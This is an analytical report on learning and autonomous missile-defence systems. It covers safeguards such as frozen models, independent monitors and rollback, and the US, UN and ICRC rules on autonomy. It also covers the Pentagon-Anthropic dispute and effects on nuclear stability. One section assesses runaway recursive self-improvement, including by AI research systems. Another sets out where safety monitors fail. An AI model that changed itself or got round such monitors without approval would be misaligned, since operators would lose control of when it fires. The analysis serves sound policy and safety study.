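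Feldman and colleagues expect opposing forces to keep adapting to each other in ways that are hard to predict. People already adapt this way when they change missiles and update defences. Automation would mainly speed this up and leave commanders less time to notice when a change had made things worse. There is no public evidence of two missile defences adapting to each other by themselves, so this concern is based on reasoning alone.

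### Runaway self-improvement

The most dramatic worry is that a system could repeatedly improve its own ability to improve until nobody could understand or control it. This would require much more than online learning, such as a vehicle learning to avoid brown ground. "Recursive self-improvement" can be a misleading phrase because the Department of Defense's guidebook uses it as another term for online learning.

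| Premise | Does it hold for a fire-control system? |
|---|---|
| The system can change whatever limits its performance | Mostly not. Software can't extend the radar's horizon or add interceptors |
| Each improvement makes the next one at least as large | Probably not. Better aim doesn't make software better at programming |
| The system can quickly tell whether a change helped | No, if it relies on real attacks |
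| It has plenty of computing power and data | Usually not. It has fixed computers, narrow inputs and few attacks to learn from |
| It can install the next version without approval | Only if people give it that authority |

The second premise matters a great deal. Suppose a defence starts with a kill probability of 70% and its first revision adds five percentage points. If each later revision adds half as much as the one before, the kill probability never reaches 80%. If every revision adds five points, it reaches 100% after six revisions.

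A defence system would need about 1,250 shots with each version of itself to distinguish reliably between kill probabilities of 0.70 and 0.75. Patriot made 11 engagements in the 2003 war. A system that changed itself after every few shots would mostly be reacting to chance, so its performance would be more likely to fluctuate than to improve rapidly.

Practising in simulation would remove the shortage of data, because the system could fire millions of shots. But if the simulated missiles didn't manoeuvre like real ones, the system could get better at intercepting them without getting better at intercepting real missiles.

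Most of these limits depend on how people design the system. A battle management network that used a large data centre, drew on many sensors and could write its own code would come closer to meeting the premises than a single battery does. The concern applies even more to AI systems that do AI research, because they work directly on software and can often test a change within hours. Such a system could help design a missile defence, but the defence would still receive the result as an update that people could test or refuse. For a fire-control system with fixed hardware, a single bad change is a much more realistic danger than endless self-improvement.

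### Safeguards and the cost of standing still

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the model, so that the fielded system can't change until someone releases a new version. The test results then remain valid while the threats and surroundings stay much the same, and operators can learn how the system behaves. But if the threats change, people may die before a new version is released.

In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a software fault made the battery's tracking less accurate the longer it ran. After more than 100 hours of continuous operation, it was searching the wrong part of the sky for the Scud. The Army had learned of a loss of accuracy from Israeli data two weeks earlier. It wrote a correction, but the correction reached Dhahran the day after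 the attack.

The failure at Dhahran strongly supports fast updates but only weakly supports online learning. Self-monitoring might have been enough if the battery had compared the expected and actual positions of objects and warned the crew when the gap grew. Dhahran also shows that software's behaviour can change even when its code stays the same.

Engineers can test a new version before it controls any launchers by running it alongside the old one and recording what it would have done. If ten ships each tracked 1,000 objects a day, this would produce 30,000 trials in three days. Many would involve the same airliners on the same routes, so they would provide less evidence than 30,000 independent trials. The method would also provide much better evidence about false engagements than about missed missiles, because friendly traffic is common and attacks are rare.

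The next step is to let the new version fire under tight limits and relax them as evidence grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars. The operator cautiously estimates how likely the cars are to run without failure over the next period, and limits their use until that estimate improves. A missile defence could start with human approval for every shot, then allow automatic fire in one small area. In wartime, though, the units under attack need the update first, as the Navy's ships did in the Red Sea.

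An independent monitor is separate software with fixed rules that can override the learned model. The Department of Defense recommends such monitors for autonomous systems in general, but warns that the limits are hard to define and that the monitors themselves need testing. For example, a monitor could block any shot at a slow track in a civil air corridor. It would be less useful against a false track from the radar, because it would probably receive the same false data.

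A monitor can often make a test vehicle safe by stopping it, but a missile defence system that stops firing may let a missile through. Its designers therefore have to decide what the monitor should do when its output conflicts with the model's. It could refer the decision to an operator if there is a minute left, but with six seconds left it must either fire or hold fire, and either could kill people.

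Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one goes wrong. The Department of Defense's manual calls for testers to support rollback and automatic alerts. Rollback depends on someone noticing the fault, which is difficult if the system records false engagements as successes. Good records make faults easier to notice. The Space Review recommends storing the system's observations, its confidence in them and its scores for the alternatives, so that investigators can tell a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad data.

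The value of waiting to test an update depends heavily on whether an attack is under way. Suppose an enemy changes its missiles, and the kill probability of a defence that hasn't been updated falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The enemy fires five missiles a day, and the defence fires one interceptor at each. Without an update, an average of 0.5 more missiles get through each day, or 15 over a 30-day test. An untested update would restore the old kill probability, but has a 5% chance of containing a fault that makes the defence fire at one in every 1,000 friendly flights. With 500 flights a day, that fault would cause about 15 mistaken firings in 30 days. Since the fault has only a 5% chance of being there, the expected number is 0.75. If the crew rolled the update back after the first mistake, the expected number would be about 0.05.

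With these invented numbers, commanders should release the update immediately and watch it closely. In a quiet month, waiting would let no extra missiles through, so they should finish the tests. The calculation also changes if nobody would notice the first mistake, or if the 5% is only a guess.

Commanders can sometimes release one update and hold back another. An update that improves predictions of a manoeuvring missile's path is less dangerous to aircraft than one that changes which tracks the system classifies as missiles. The division is imperfect, because the interceptor that hit the F/A-18 in 2003 found the jet with its own seeker. But if engineers keep the two kinds of software separate, they can release better prediction software within days during a war and leave the classification rules frozen until the new ones have passed their trials.

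## Which rules limit autonomy and learning in missile defence?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a missile defence may fire automatically if its use complies with the ordinary laws of war. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that those laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. More specific limits come from national policy and, in one recent dispute, from a company's contract. These rules generally allow automatic fire at incoming missiles but treat software that changes itself more cautiously.

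### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so Phalanx and Patriot both meet it in automatic mode.

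A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The software may find targets, rank them and recommend one, as long as the operator makes the final choice. Patriot's semi-automatic mode therefore seems to qualify, even if the operator has only a few seconds to accept the recommendation.

The directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, and it doesn't require a human in the loop. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither version explains what "appropriate" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify this, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint.

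The US government has defended the vagueness at the United Nations, arguing that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. This is reasonable, since a gun with six seconds to respond can't have the same approval procedure as an interceptor with ten minutes. But the government could have written different standards for different cases. Without any standard, an outsider can't show that a particular level of judgement is too low.

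The directive also requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Many missile defences are exempt from this review. According to DefenseScoop, the exemption covers operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets" (equipment, as opposed to people) to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations and their personnel. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgement.

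The exemption has grown. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered the "local defense" of crewed bases and the onboard defence of crewed vehicles and ships. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which one ship might fire to protect another, and the defence of drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

Orbiting interceptors don't fit easily into any of these categories. An interceptor that attacks a missile over North Korea to protect Boston is not defending a base or a ship. If Golden Dome's interceptors could fire without human approval, the directive would probably require senior officials to review them. Such a review seems right, since a mistaken shot could destroy another country's space rocket.

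The exemption is less convincing for Patriot because it depends on what the system protects and how quickly the attack arrives, but not on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. The exemption treats a gun on a ship in an empty ocean the same as a battery beneath a busy air route. The word "materiel" doesn't solve this problem. Someone could argue that a jet is equipment even with a pilot inside, and software that mistakes a jet for a missile would classify it as equipment anyway.

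The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that a system must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example because of machine learning. The tests must show that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended.

Read strictly, the directive rules out most online learning, because a system would need new tests each time it changed its classification rules. It might still allow a system to adjust one number within limits that engineers tested beforehand. The directive seems to leave a good deal of discretion over how much retesting a small change needs.

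### Was the directive replaced in 2026?

President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, but there is no public report that it has finished. In a June 2026 memorandum, he told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and called for AI systems to be reliable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva. The deadline therefore fell in early September.

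The lack of an announcement is fairly weak evidence that the rules haven't changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without telling the public, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

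That assurance is hard to reconcile with Phalanx unless the official meant something narrow by "AI", such as learned models, which Phalanx isn't known to use for choosing targets. People disagree about the directive partly because they disagree about terms like this. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them.

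MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Development teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used.

This would cover an engineer who used an AI tool to rewrite part of Patriot's fire-control software. It would less clearly cover a classifier retrained overnight, because the code could stay the same while millions of learned numbers changed. A rule that applied to any change that alters which tracks the system fires at would avoid this gap.

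### When does a system that learns become a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

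Each state does its own legal reviews, and most keep the results secret. No international body checks them. An incoming missile is a lawful target, so reviewers of a missile defence would mainly need to examine whether the system can tell missiles from airliners where the military plans to use it.

Article 36 was written long before anyone had to ask what happens if a weapon's software changes after the review. One view is that the reviewers judged a particular way of choosing targets, so their conclusion no longer holds if the system chooses differently. Another is that the weapon stays the same, because the reviewers approved a system that learns. This second view makes sense only if they considered everything the system might learn, which they could hardly do for a classifier that keeps retraining itself.

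The Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons said that states should review existing weapons after modifying them, as well as new ones. Reviewing every change would be impractical, and a software patch that corrects the clock doesn't raise a legal question. A UN draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should review a change if it significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the effects the weapon is expected to have.

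A threshold like this can fail when a system changes in small steps. Suppose a defence may fire automatically only at tracks faster than 250 metres per second, and the software lowers that limit by 2 metres per second each night. No single change looks significant, but after 20 nights the limit is 210, and the defence could fire automatically at a friendly jet flying at 220. States could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that lawyers reviewed, instead of with the previous night's.

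A weapon's surroundings can matter as much as its software. Learning hadn't changed the Patriot rule that misclassified the Tornado in 2003, but the rule was too broad for the war in which the Army used it. A legal review that approved the rule for one kind of airspace would have been poor evidence that it was suitable for another. This is a reason to review a weapon again when its use changes, whether or not it can learn.

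### How the UN drafts treat missile defences

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for about ten years. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

The group's draft of December 2025 covers any weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It does not exempt missile defences, although it leaves open the possibility of excluding some types later. It covers a weapon even if a human sets the parameters of its targets, as an Aegis crew does, or if the weapon is used only to destroy objects.

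The draft doesn't ban every weapon it covers. France and several other countries stressed this in September 2025 when they argued for a broad definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The draft prohibits attacks on civilians, weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, and weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as those laws require. These prohibitions wouldn't normally apply to a ship's gun firing at missiles. For weapons that remain legal, the draft lists measures that states "should" take. The table applies some of them to two very different defences.

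| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Orbiting interceptors that fire without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The crew controls when the mode is on, and the magazine is small | Possible in software, but the system would have to watch for launches all the time |
| Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter | A few kilometres around the ship | The perimeter would include other countries' territory |
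| Be able to deactivate it in time | An operator can stop the gun but not shells in the air | Needs a working link to the satellites |
| Prevent real-time learning from significantly changing mission parameters | Fixed rules satisfy this | Depends on the software |

The measure on real-time learning is the most important for a system that improves itself. It allows changes that a human approves, and it doesn't seem to forbid minor changes made without approval. A battery might be allowed to adjust its estimate of its own kill probability, but probably not to teach itself a new definition of a hostile aircraft unless someone approved the definition first. The draft doesn't define "mission parameters" or "significantly", so a government could argue about many cases in between.

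The December text was a draft. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, with 128 countries agreeing, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made large changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The measure on learning was therefore under discussion, but governments did not necessarily accept it.

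### China and the Red Cross on learning

In 2022 China proposed to the UN group that countries ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve. Evolving here means that a weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

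The list describes only weapons with all five characteristics, so it isn't a general rule against online learning. It wouldn't cover a missile defence system that rewrote its classification rules every night but had an off switch. Such a system would probably fall outside the list for other reasons too, since humans decide where to put it and it isn't built to attack people. In its proposal, China therefore condemns learning mainly in weapons that hardly any military would want. In September, China welcomed the experts' report in a short statement that didn't mention this definition.

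The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would go further. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on ones that target people directly. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its operator can't predict the outcome of using force, whether the problem stems from the weapon's design or arises during use. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, subject to limits on their targets, location, duration, circumstances and scale.

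Most missile defences with fixed rules would probably pass this test. A ship's crew doesn't know which missile Phalanx will shoot at or when, but does know roughly what kind of object it will fire at and how far away. A single interceptor may miss, but that doesn't matter much because engineers can estimate the odds in advance.

A system that changes its own criteria for identifying targets is much harder to justify on these terms. The ICRC is especially worried about AI that can respond differently to the same situation, and online learning adds a similar problem. Freezing the model would help a great deal, but a frozen classifier can still fail in ways nobody foresaw, as Patriot's hand-written rules did in 2003.

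### The November 2026 review conference

The countries in the convention met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' report. They agreed early on 21 November to spend two more years developing an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted countries to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

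Much of the trouble was over the word "negotiate". Some delegations refused to accept it, so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

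Governments interpret the language of human control differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the experts' references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase. On that reading, a government could endorse the text without changing its automatic defences.

The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere without the others' consent, as governments did with landmines. Such a treaty would probably come sooner and be stricter, but it wouldn't bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

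The delay probably matters less for missile defence than for weapons that target people. Neither the ICRC nor the December draft would ban today's ship guns, and a treaty along those lines would mostly require practices that a careful military should want anyway. The delay matters more for systems that learn, because governments find it easier to give up a capability before they field it, and defences that rewrite their own firing rules don't seem to have been fielded yet.

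### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, an American company that makes the AI model Claude, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and to power fully autonomous weapons.

*The Washington Post* reported in February 2026 that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. A defence official summarised Amodei's answer as telling the Pentagon to call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. NBC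 News also reported that the company had offered in December 2025 to allow its models to be used for missile and cyber defence.

No public record establishes what Amodei said in the conversation. Each side had a reason to prefer its own version. The official's version made Anthropic look like a danger in an emergency, and the company's made the Pentagon's complaint look invented. If the written offer was as broad as Anthropic says, the remark matters less, because nobody would have needed to call for permission.

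On a podcast in March, Michael argued more generally that a human operator might not be able to judge a target in time, but an AI system could. His example was a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond.

Ninety seconds is short, but that alone doesn't rule out human approval. A 10-second approval would use 11% of the time, and an operator who needed 5 seconds per shot could approve 18 shots. Michael's argument is stronger for a large attack, or if sensors and software take most of the 90 seconds before anyone can decide. To judge it, an outsider would need to know when the 90 seconds begin and what has to happen in that time.

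A defence that must react quickly also doesn't necessarily need Claude. Phalanx and Aegis fire automatically without a language model, and the German simulation with GPT-4o mini didn't show that a language model assigns interceptors better than ordinary software. A language model might be more useful for combining intelligence reports or helping staff plan, and neither task requires it to decide when to fire.

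Anthropic's main objection was about reliability. Amodei wrote in February that today's most advanced AI models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability. Better evidence of reliability could in principle remove this objection.

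The Pentagon could answer that judging reliability is its own job. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic tests, and the military knows more about missiles and air defence than a software company does. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail. These are good reasons for the two to test a system together, but they don't settle who should decide if they disagree about the results.

Missile defence is also an unusually favourable case for autonomy because the intended target has nobody in it, a missed threat could kill thousands of people, and there may be very little time to respond. Someone can accept automatic fire at missiles and still oppose automatic fire at soldiers or cars. Anthropic's reported offer would have treated these cases differently, whereas a clause allowing all lawful uses would not.

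The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage military systems. The label also restricts the company's dealings with defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

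### What a contract can limit

A contract can be more specific than the directive or the UN draft. For instance, it could allow a model to rank incoming missiles but forbid it to change the rules for identifying aircraft. It can also take effect as soon as two parties sign it, while the UN talks have taken more than ten years. A supplier that knows its model's weaknesses may also insist on a limit that government officials would not have thought of.

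But a contract covers only one company's product. Anthropic's terms would not have affected Phalanx or a rival's model, and a customer as large as the Pentagon can usually find another supplier. The Pentagon can also pressure a company in ways an ordinary customer can't, as the supply-chain designation shows. Contractual limits are much more likely to last if several leading companies insist on the same ones.

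The company's limits are also hard to enforce. It may not be able to see how the military uses its model on secret networks. If it did discover a breach, its main remedy would be to withdraw the model, and doing that during a missile attack could lead to deaths. The Pentagon's worry about this is legitimate, regardless of what Amodei said to Michael. To address it, the two sides could agree on the permitted uses beforehand, and the company could promise not to cut off service during an operation, leaving any dispute until afterwards.

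OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Under the wording that OpenAI published, which cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the military won't use its system to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the agreement holds the Pentagon to the policies that existed when they signed it. If that is right, the update to the directive that Trump ordered in June shouldn't weaken the limit. The agreement would still permit a good deal of automatic fire, because the 2023 directive doesn't require a human to approve each shot.

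## What would adaptive defences do to arms control and nuclear stability?

A better missile defence can make nuclear war more likely if it leads a rival to doubt its own ability to retaliate. Nuclear-armed states deter each other largely by threatening retaliation. If one side could destroy most of the other's missiles on the ground and then shoot down most of the rest, the other side would have a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to launch them before they were destroyed. This could happen even if the side with the defence never meant to attack.

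The concern applies mainly to defences against long-range missiles. Phalanx can't stop a warhead heading for a city, so new software for it hardly affects the nuclear balance. An update to the interceptors in Alaska, or to a future network of orbiting interceptors, might affect it.

### What the ABM Treaty counted

The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty. According to its preamble, limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons. The treaty barred each country from defending its whole territory but allowed it to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area per country. The Soviet Union kept the area around Moscow, and the United States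 kept a missile field, where it briefly operated the Safeguard system.

The treaty also limited radars. A country could put them at no more than six sites around its capital, each up to 3 km across, or have two large and 18 smaller radars at its missile field. Countries couldn't base defences at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, or build launchers that reload quickly. The only "automatic" equipment the text mentions is for reloading. The treaty lists interceptors, launchers and radars as the current parts of a defence, but not the computers that connect them.

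Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. A joint commission discussed doubtful cases. Either side could modernise its permitted systems, so improving their software broke no rule. But neither could give other weapons, such as ordinary air defences, the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test them for that purpose. An outsider could enforce this rule only by watching tests, because a weapon might look the same before and after it gained that ability.

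President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. No treaty has capped American or Russian missile defences since.

### No limits on offence either

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers but did not limit interceptors. It also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years,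 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the balance of deterrence, such as building up its missile defences. Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea "good" but that Washington hadn't replied by late February. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that Trump turned the offer down. The United States would have found it hard to accept the offer in full while building Golden Dome.

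The United States wants any new treaty to include China, which refuses. China has an estimated 600 warheads, compared with around 4,000 each for Russia and the United States, according to The News International's *Russia says ready to talk to US on nuclear limits*.

The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Kimball points out that the same countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022. He adds that the five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

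### The same 100 interceptors

Suppose a country has 100 interceptors and fires one at each incoming warhead until it runs out. The attacker uses no decoys. The table shows how many warheads get through, on average, before and after an update that raises each interceptor's kill probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Incoming warheads | Get through at 0.5 | Get through at 0.9 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
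| 1,000, in a full attack | 950 | 910 | 4% |
| 100, the survivors of a first strike | 50 | 10 | 80% |

After the update, the interceptors stop 40 more warheads in both cases. That makes little difference to a full attack, but it removes most of the retaliation. An inspector could not detect the change by counting interceptors, because the number stays at 100.

Without the update, the defender would need about 340 interceptors to let only ten of the 100 survivors through if it had to fire them all at once, or 180 if it could check each result before firing again. A satellite would probably detect the construction of 80 new silos and would certainly detect the construction of 240.

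The rival could respond by building more warheads. If a first strike destroys 90% of its 1,000 warheads, the rival would need 1,400 to get 50 through again, so 40 extra interceptions could lead it to build 400 more. It could instead put more of its missiles on submarines or trucks, so that 14% survive instead of 10%. Or it could add one convincing decoy for each surviving warhead. Half the interceptors would then go to decoys, and about 55 warheads would get through, more than before the update.

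Even after the update, striking first would be an enormous risk for the defender. Its chance of stopping all 100 warheads would be about one in 38,000, and ten nuclear warheads could kill millions of people. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the defender would need a kill probability above 0.993. A leader who understood these odds would be very unlikely to attack. But the rival can't count on that, and its generals may plan for a leader who has been told the defence works better than it does.

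Small arsenals are more vulnerable to missile defence. If North Korea could launch 20 single warheads without decoys, the defender could fire five interceptors at each. Even if each interceptor had a kill probability of only 0.5, fewer than one warhead would get through on average, assuming that interceptors miss independently. The United States built its ground-based defence for roughly this kind of attack, so North Korea has the strongest reason to worry about American interceptors and to add decoys.

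### How much could software add?

No public study seems to measure how much software alone could raise the kill probability against intercontinental missiles. A rough breakdown with invented numbers shows where the limits are. Suppose 85% of interceptors work mechanically, 70% of those aim at the warhead instead of debris, and 84% of those hit it:

$$0.85 \times 0.70 \times 0.84 \approx 0.50$$

If better software halved the errors in aiming and hitting, the kill probability would rise to about 0.66, and about 34 of the 100 surviving warheads would get through instead of 50. Perfect software would raise it only to 0.85, because hardware failures, such as a faulty rocket motor, would remain. In this example, a jump from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore also need better hardware.

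Decoys tighten the limit. If a warhead and a balloon look the same to every sensor, no program can tell them apart. A new sensor might, but engineers would have to build and launch it, which rivals could probably detect. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* argues that none of the American systems has demonstrated that it can stop even one missile under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. In the talk *The "Golden Dome"*, Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes the American Physical Society's similar judgement that the ground-based defence will remain unreliable for 15 years "against more than the simplest attacks". These assessments suggest that a software update is unlikely to achieve 0.9 suddenly, at least against Russia or China.

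Software could add more by coordinating interceptors. Suppose the 100 interceptors belong to separate batteries that choose their targets at random. Some warheads would attract several interceptors and others none, so at a kill probability of 0.5 about 61 of the 100 warheads would get through. If a network assigned each of the same interceptors a different warhead, about 50 would get through.

*Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* (Liang, 2025) reports that a leaked plan for Golden Dome gave a role to Patriot and a land version of Aegis, which the military built for other purposes. A treaty that counted interceptors would have to settle whether to include these in the total. Their original purpose would be a poor guide, because an update can change what a weapon can do, as the Aegis shot at a satellite showed in 2008.

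### Can anyone verify software?

Rivals would have much less warning of an improvement in a missile defence system's software than of one in its hardware. Satellites can photograph a silo but not the code in a battery's computer. Software can also change faster: the U.S. Navy can now sometimes update a ship's combat system in days, whereas building a missile field takes years.

Neither side is likely to show the other its code, because a rival that learned how the defence distinguishes warheads from decoys could build decoys that pass the test. Inspectors could instead record a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the software file. Any change to the file would change the hash, so inspectors could tell whether the software had been altered since their last visit without learning what it does. But the hash wouldn't show whether engineers had corrected a clock or doubled the kill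 probability, and inspectors would have to trust that the file they checked was the one running in the battery.

Even full access to the code wouldn't be enough to determine the kill probability, which also depends on the sensors, the interceptors and the attacker's missiles.

Flight tests reveal more, because a rival that could observe ten realistic tests could usually tell a strong defence from a weak one. A defence with a kill probability of 0.9 would hit at least eight of ten targets about 93% of the time, while one with a kill probability of 0.5 would do so only about 5% of the time. But tests can credibly show only that a defence is strong, because a country that wanted to look harmless could miss on purpose, test only easy targets or keep its best software out of the tests.

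A system that learned in service would be even harder to verify. Its software hash would change constantly, and a declaration that was accurate when made might become wrong within months without the system's owners noticing. No public account describes such a system, so ordinary secret updates are the more immediate problem.

When states can't verify a capability, they tend to plan for the worst. The News International reports that security analysts expect this to push the United States and Russia towards larger arsenals now that New START has ended. Suppose a defender has 100 interceptors, each aimed at a different warhead with a kill probability of 0.5, but its rival assumes 0.9. The rival builds enough warheads for 140 to survive a first strike, expecting 50 to get through the defence, when 90 actually would. By keeping its software secret, the defender would face a larger retaliation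 than if the rival had known the true kill probability.

### Golden Dome and the responses to it

Trump's order of January 2025 set two aims with different implications for a rival. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* quotes the order as saying that the defence should protect citizens against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland" and guarantee that the United States can retaliate. The ABM Treaty banned defence of the whole country but allowed something close to the second aim, since defending a capital or missile field mainly protects the leaders and weapons needed for retaliation.

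The first stage focuses on rogue states and surprise strikes on leaders, which fits the more limited aim fairly well. But the order also covers attacks from "peer" countries and calls for ways to stop missiles before launch. Together with a national defence, these provisions could look to Moscow or Beijing like preparation for a first strike.

*Golden Dome Dangers* (2025), a Harvard professor's essay on Naked Capitalism, reports that Putin and Xi have both warned that Golden Dome is destabilising. The professor has taken part in talks with Russian and Chinese nuclear experts for decades and describes their fear of American missile defences as a consistent theme. The fear therefore seems genuine, though it is also a useful public talking point.

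War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* lists weapons that could defeat or avoid a defence. In 2018 Putin presented several as a direct response to America's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They include Sarmat, a heavy missile that could approach the United States from the south; the Avangard glider; the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik; and Poseidon, an underwater drone for destroying coastal cities. Russia is also developing a missile whose warheads separate on their own small rocket stages, which would make interception in the boost phase much harder. China has tested a weapon that enters orbit and can come down from an undefended direction.

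Guetlein cites some of the same weapons as reasons to build Golden Dome. Both arguments could be right, because each side can treat the other's last step as a reason for its next. It is harder to say how much of the growth in arsenals American defences caused. Putin had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600, according to the Los Angeles Times, and much of that growth came before Trump announced Golden Dome. Older American defences may have contributed, but China's wish to be a stronger power generally may have too.

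Supporters say a defence deters attacks by making their results uncertain. Guetlein told the Senate that Golden Dome would force adversaries "to question whether an attack could ever succeed". He also expects it to give leaders more room to decide. A president who expects a defence to stop a single missile has less reason to retaliate before anyone knows who fired it.

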